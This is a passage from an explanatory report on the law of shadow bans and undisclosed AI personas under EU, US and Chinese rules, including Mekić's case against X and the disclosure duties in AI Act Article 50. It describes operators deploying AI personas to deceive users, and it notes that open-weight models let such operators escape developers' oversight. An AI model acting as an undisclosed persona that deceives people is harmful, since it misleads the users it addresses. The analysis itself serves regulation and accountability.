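Encrypted messaging solves part of this problem for friends who can meet. Apps such as Signal let two people compare a code in person to confirm that each has the other's real key. If neither phone is compromised and the app works as described, nobody else can then forge messages from either of them. The company that carries the messages could still drop some, but if every message had a number, the recipient would notice a gap when the next one arrived. Comparing codes with someone known only online proves much less, because it confirms a secure connection to whoever runs that account, who could be the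 operator.

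## What do laws and platform rules require, and what do they miss?

Users would need few of these checks if operators had to disclose when they restrict a user's posts and when the accounts replying to that user are machines. European Union law now requires both disclosures in most cases. The United States has no general federal law requiring either, although its consumer-protection rules apply to many fake people used to sell something.

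### The European duty to explain a restriction

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must send a statement of reasons when it restricts a user because it considers their content illegal or against its terms. This applies to demotion and other cuts in visibility as well as removals and suspensions, according to the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The statement must arrive by the day the restriction begins and explain what the service did, which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used software to decide, and how the user can appeal.

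The law therefore covers shadow bans in both the narrow and the broad sense. A service doesn't have to give the user a statement when it has no contact details for them, when it is obeying an official order against illegal content, or when the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The last exception would cover a thousand advertisements for a fake cure, but not a thousand honest advertisements, or a thousand copies of a political slogan, because the slogan isn't commercial. A person who posts one insult a day is entitled to a statement, although forum administrators designed the shadow ban for people like that.

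Demotion is the hardest restriction to define. One workable reading is that a platform demotes a post when it lowers the post's relevance score because of a rule. This excludes changes to the relevance formula. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had once counted an "angry" reaction for more than a like and later cut its weight to zero. Posts that made people angry presumably lost reach, but the change didn't penalize any individual author, so Facebook had no individual penalty to report. Even if platforms complied fully with Article 17, many drops in views would remain unexplained.

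### Danny Mekić's case against X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher with more than 20,000 followers on X (formerly Twitter), shared a news report about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. He objected that hundreds of millions of people's chats would be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals. X's software flagged the post, which contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X then stopped suggesting his account to people who tried to mention him and hid his posts from search results and from the feeds of people who didn't follow him. Mekić learned of this two days later from other users.

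He wrote to X and got an automatic reply saying that a specialist would soon review his request. X said it sent a general explanation in November, but he denied receiving it. In January 2024, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction but broke no rules, and that X had lifted the restriction.

By then Mekić had sued, representing himself under a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. X argued that his claim was too large for this procedure, because setting up the customer contact point he wanted would cost more than that. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) replied that what mattered was the value of the claim to him. X's other arguments also failed:

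- X said he could still use the main functions of the service. The court held that he was entitled to the ones he had lost as well.
- X said its terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The court found such a term unfair to consumers.
- X said Article 17 concerns restrictions on particular posts, not on a whole account. The court answered that restricting an account restricts every post in it.
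- X said that explaining every restriction would be disproportionate on so large a platform. The court pointed out that the DSA demands more of large platforms, not less.

The court concluded that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a declaration or order about this, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm. It did declare a breach of contract and award him $1.87, the price of about six days of his subscription. It also ordered X to give him a proper contact point or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

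*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes the $1.87 as apparently the first damages award under the DSA. But the court awarded it for the breach of contract, so a user with a free account could not have claimed it on the same basis. The ruling also leaves platforms with little reason to explain themselves promptly, since X avoided an order under Article 17 by doing so after Mekić had sued.

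X told the court that the small-claims procedure allowed no appeal. An appeal ruling in April 2026 came in a separate case, in which Mekić used data-protection law to demand the information X held about him. This included notes from Guano, X's internal log of moderation decisions. X had blacked out large parts of the notes, claiming they contained trade secrets. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the appeal judges read the full notes and rejected most of these claims because X described general dangers without showing how disclosing Mekić's data would cause them. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that X faces a fine of €4,000 for each day it fails to comply.

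### Enforcement since then

Few users will go to court over $1.87, so the law depends heavily on regulators. Mekić also asked the Dutch regulator, ACM, to enforce Article 17 against X, but ACM refused. According to its decision, *Afwijzing verzoek tot handhaving tegen X*, ACM had offered him the chance to withdraw the request, partly because a refusal might damage his court case, but he declined. Van Bruggen (2026) explains in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch government's answers to parliament, that ACM may see less need to act when a civil court is already handling a dispute. This saves public money, but a user who sues may lose the regulator's help.

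Leerssen mentions a larger award by a Belgian court, which ordered Meta to pay Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, €27,279.03 for wrongful and undisclosed restrictions. That case also relied on data-protection law because the events took place before the DSA applied.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. ACM's *First fine for non-compliance with the DSA* attributes the fine to misleading blue checkmarks, an opaque advertising archive and poor access to data for researchers. None of the three violations involves shadow bans, but the checkmarks are relevant to fake participants because X was selling a badge that people could mistake for proof of identity.

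Platforms must also send copies of their statements of reasons, without personal details, to a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared this database with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows how often platforms said in each source that they had acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. The two figures should roughly match.

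| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

A missing database entry doesn't prove that the user received no notice, because the platform sends the two separately. Trujillo and colleagues also warn that platforms may count actions in different ways. The spam exception could explain part of X's gap. In *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion for Mekić's appeal, Irion, Leerssen and Metikos report that X took about 4.53 million actions under its terms in the Netherlands between October 2024 and March 2025, 4.42 million of them for spam or platform manipulation. If the same share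 applied to the 20.9 million actions, about 540,000 would have been for other reasons, and X filed no statements for those either.

### American attempts to ban shadow banning

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing their users' views. Florida's law prohibited platforms from shadow banning posts by or about political candidates, and required them to notify any other user they shadow-banned. It defined shadow banning broadly enough to include almost any deliberate cut in visibility. The Texas law prohibited platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include large platforms, challenged both laws.

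In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws might apply to. But the majority wrote that choosing and ordering posts for a feed like Facebook's is expression that the First Amendment protects, and that a state can't override those choices just to produce a better balance of opinion. This makes a ban on demotion very hard to defend in the United States. A duty only to notify users is more likely to survive a challenge, because courts would consider whether writing the explanations burdens the platform's expression too much.

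Federal action in 2025 did not create such a duty. An executive order in January told federal agencies not to pressure platforms into suppressing lawful speech, but it did not cover the platforms' own decisions. In February, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public for examples of platforms denying or degrading people's access because of what they said. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company might be liable if it promises never to shadow ban and then does so, but it faces much less risk if it makes no such promise.

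### The European duty to disclose a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Companies that provide systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect.

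The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its other duties. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that the only extension under Article 50 gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the duty to disclose a chatbot took effect on 2 August as scheduled. The Commission had adopted guidelines on these duties two weeks earlier, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

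These rules fit a customer-service chatbot better than a simulated crowd. An operator who builds forty personas on a rented language model and lets them answer people automatically probably counts as the provider of the resulting system, and so has to disclose it. But if an employee pastes a chatbot's replies into a forum, no AI system is interacting directly with the reader. A bot that sends fixed messages may not count as AI at all. The marking rule doesn't fill these gaps, because readers can't see the mark and a short reply leaves little room for one. The Act also requires visible labels on AI-written text, but only if it is published to inform the public about matters of public interest and no person has taken editorial responsibility for it.

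Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some uses even if the operator is willing to disclose them. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A fake investment club run by AI would almost certainly be banned. It is less clear whether the ban covers heaven banning. The fictional Albert Tallan was deceived for a long time, but he mainly came to think too highly of himself, and a court would have to decide whether that was significant harm.

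### American and Chinese rules on fake people

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits secretly using a bot to deceive someone in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't cover a bot that only flatters people or keeps them company. AB 410, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a broader requirement that bots identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. That law was written for apps in which a user knowingly opens a conversation with one character, and it is unclear whether it covers personas hidden among the members of a forum.

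The FTC relies on a general ban on deceptive practices, which it used against Ashley Madison. In 2014, it settled with JDI Dating, whose websites sent new users messages from invented members and charged them to reply. The sites had marked the fake profiles with a small symbol, but the FTC said users were unlikely to notice or understand it. In 2024, NGL, an app for anonymous messages, agreed to pay $5 million to settle charges that included sending users fake messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then selling them hints about the senders. An FTC rule from the same year prohibits knowingly buying or selling fake followers or views to exaggerate someone's influence for commercial purposes.

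These cases suggest that a platform using invented people to make money from its users would be in legal trouble even without a law on AI. The FTC would have a harder case if the personas were on a free service and never tried to sell anything. It would have to show that the deception affected people's choices as consumers, such as whether to keep using the service.

China's rules focus on content. Since September 2025, AI services have had to put visible labels on text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the files. Platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers about posts that are, or may be, AI-generated. A service can supply text without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Rules in force since March 2022 prohibit platforms from using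 algorithms to register fake accounts or produce fake likes and comments. State censorship continues alongside these rules, none of which would require WeChat to tell users that it had blocked a message about Tiananmen.

### Four cases under the rules

The table applies these rules to operators and users in each place. "Unclear" means that the rules don't plainly address the case or that the answer depends on facts such as the harm done.

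| Case | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow ban by a platform | Must be disclosed, except for deceptive bulk advertising and a few other cases | Generally allowed; unclear if the platform has promised not to do it | Unclear |
| Feed that a platform seeds with undisclosed bots | AI that talks to users must be disclosed; simple scripts are unclear | Prohibited if it deceives customers into paying; otherwise unclear | Fake accounts and comments are prohibited |
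| Private group of AI personas run by an outsider | Fraud is prohibited; AI that replies automatically must be disclosed; pasted replies are unclear | Fraud is prohibited; a group that sells nothing and seeks no votes is unclear | AI-written text must be labelled |
| Heaven banning by a platform | The hidden posts and the AI replies must both be disclosed; the practice is prohibited if significant harm is likely | Hiding the posts is generally allowed; the false replies are unclear unless they help to sell something | Fake accounts are prohibited; hiding the posts is unclear |

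Disclosure rules add little when the operator is already a criminal, as in the private group. The OPCOPRO fraudsters would not have labelled their personas, and the SEC could sue over Morocoin without any law about bots. The rules matter more for companies that regulators can identify and find, and that have something to lose.

Section 230 might not protect an American platform that heaven-banned a user. The law protects US platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from claims about a company's own words. Replies that the platform's software wrote for invented users would probably count as the company's own words, though courts have not settled how the law applies to AI-generated text.

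### Would notice of every restriction help spammers?

Extending Article 17's duty to notify users of restrictions to other countries would be the most direct remedy for shadow bans. Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) makes the main objection, that the duty stops platforms from using shadow bans against bad actors, as they have for decades. Trolls would learn that they had lost their audience, demand detailed reasons and argue about them. Spammers could use the notices to find out what the filter catches.

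Techdirt is right that a disclosed shadow ban is no longer a shadow ban. But platforms can still suspend trolls openly, and the research on Reddit gives little sign that explaining removals makes people behave worse. The objection to disclosure is stronger for spammers, who have a financial reason to study every notice, but the DSA already exempts deceptive bulk advertising from its notice requirement. If X's Dutch figures are typical, more than 97 per cent of its actions under its own rules concern spam or manipulation, so a platform could withhold notices from a great many spammers and still notify most ordinary users.

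X made a similar objection, arguing that giving users their moderation records would help bad actors. Irion and colleagues replied that the records show the result of a decision, not the method behind it. Someone would need a large number of results to work out the method, and the method changes often. Spammers who check their own posts learn of a restriction anyway.

In a sensible compromise, the appeal court required X to give the dates of its automated actions but let it withhold the exact times, which bot operators could use to work out how quickly its defences react. Platforms could likewise notify users promptly that a restriction exists and how to appeal, while leaving out technical details that would help someone evade the filter.

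The exception covers only commercial content, not political propaganda. If X had restricted its 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts under the DSA without knowing of an official order, it might have owed each of them a statement. Lawmakers could let platforms delay notice when they have specific evidence that one operator controls many accounts, and have an outside auditor review a sample of these cases. A blanket exception for "manipulation" would be too easy to abuse, since the platform would decide who was manipulating.

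### Other safeguards

A platform could show each user how many verified people were able to see a post. This would expose a shadow ban in the narrow sense, because the number would be zero, and it would also expose the fake crowd in a heaven ban. The operator supplies the count, however, so it could lie or fill the audience with rented personhood credentials. But a false count would be much easier to prosecute than silence about the audience, because it would be a specific written statement that a regulator could check against the server's records and that employees would know to be false. To protect readers' privacy, the platform could show a range instead of an exact number when an audience is small.

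Lawmakers could also ban undisclosed simulated audiences, even where nothing is sold. A broadly worded ban would also cover bots in games, consented experiments and characters like Daisy that waste fraudsters' time. In the United States, it might also restrict lawful anonymous speech. A narrower rule could apply only when one operator presents several artificial accounts to someone as independent people, with exceptions for consented research and anti-fraud work. SocialAI would remain legal because its users know the followers are artificial. The rule would close the main gap in American law by covering undisclosed artificial crowds on free services that sell nothing.

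Access for auditors helps where users can't prove on their own that a platform has restricted them. Leerssen notes that Mekić could prove his restriction with a simple search, but someone whose posts a platform has demoted in recommendations may have no way to prove it. The DSA gives researchers rights to platforms' data, and courts have begun to enforce them. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reports that a Berlin court ordered X to share public data on the reach of posts about Hungary's April election.

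Public data would not reveal a heaven ban, because only one person would see the false replies. Checking a sample of users wouldn't work well either. If a platform did this to one user in 100,000, an auditor who examined 1,000 random users would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding a case. A better method would be to search the whole system for accounts whose posts have reached exactly one person, then find out who runs them. This search needs delivery records but not the text of anyone's messages, which limits the usual privacy concern. A dishonest platform could still falsify the records. Trujillo and colleagues note that their method can't detect actions that a platform leaves out of both its database entries and its reports. Auditors would therefore need to choose the queries themselves and test the answers with planted accounts.

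The companies that make language models can also refuse to supply the personas. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, requires businesses to tell consumers that a chatbot is AI, and OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT for covert political posts. A developer can sometimes see that one customer is requesting the words of forty supposedly independent people, which no reader can see. However, an operator can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it writes. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, and casual replies don't require a leading model. Developers' rules would therefore do little to stop a determined operator, but they could stop careless ones like the operator of the fox8 botnet.
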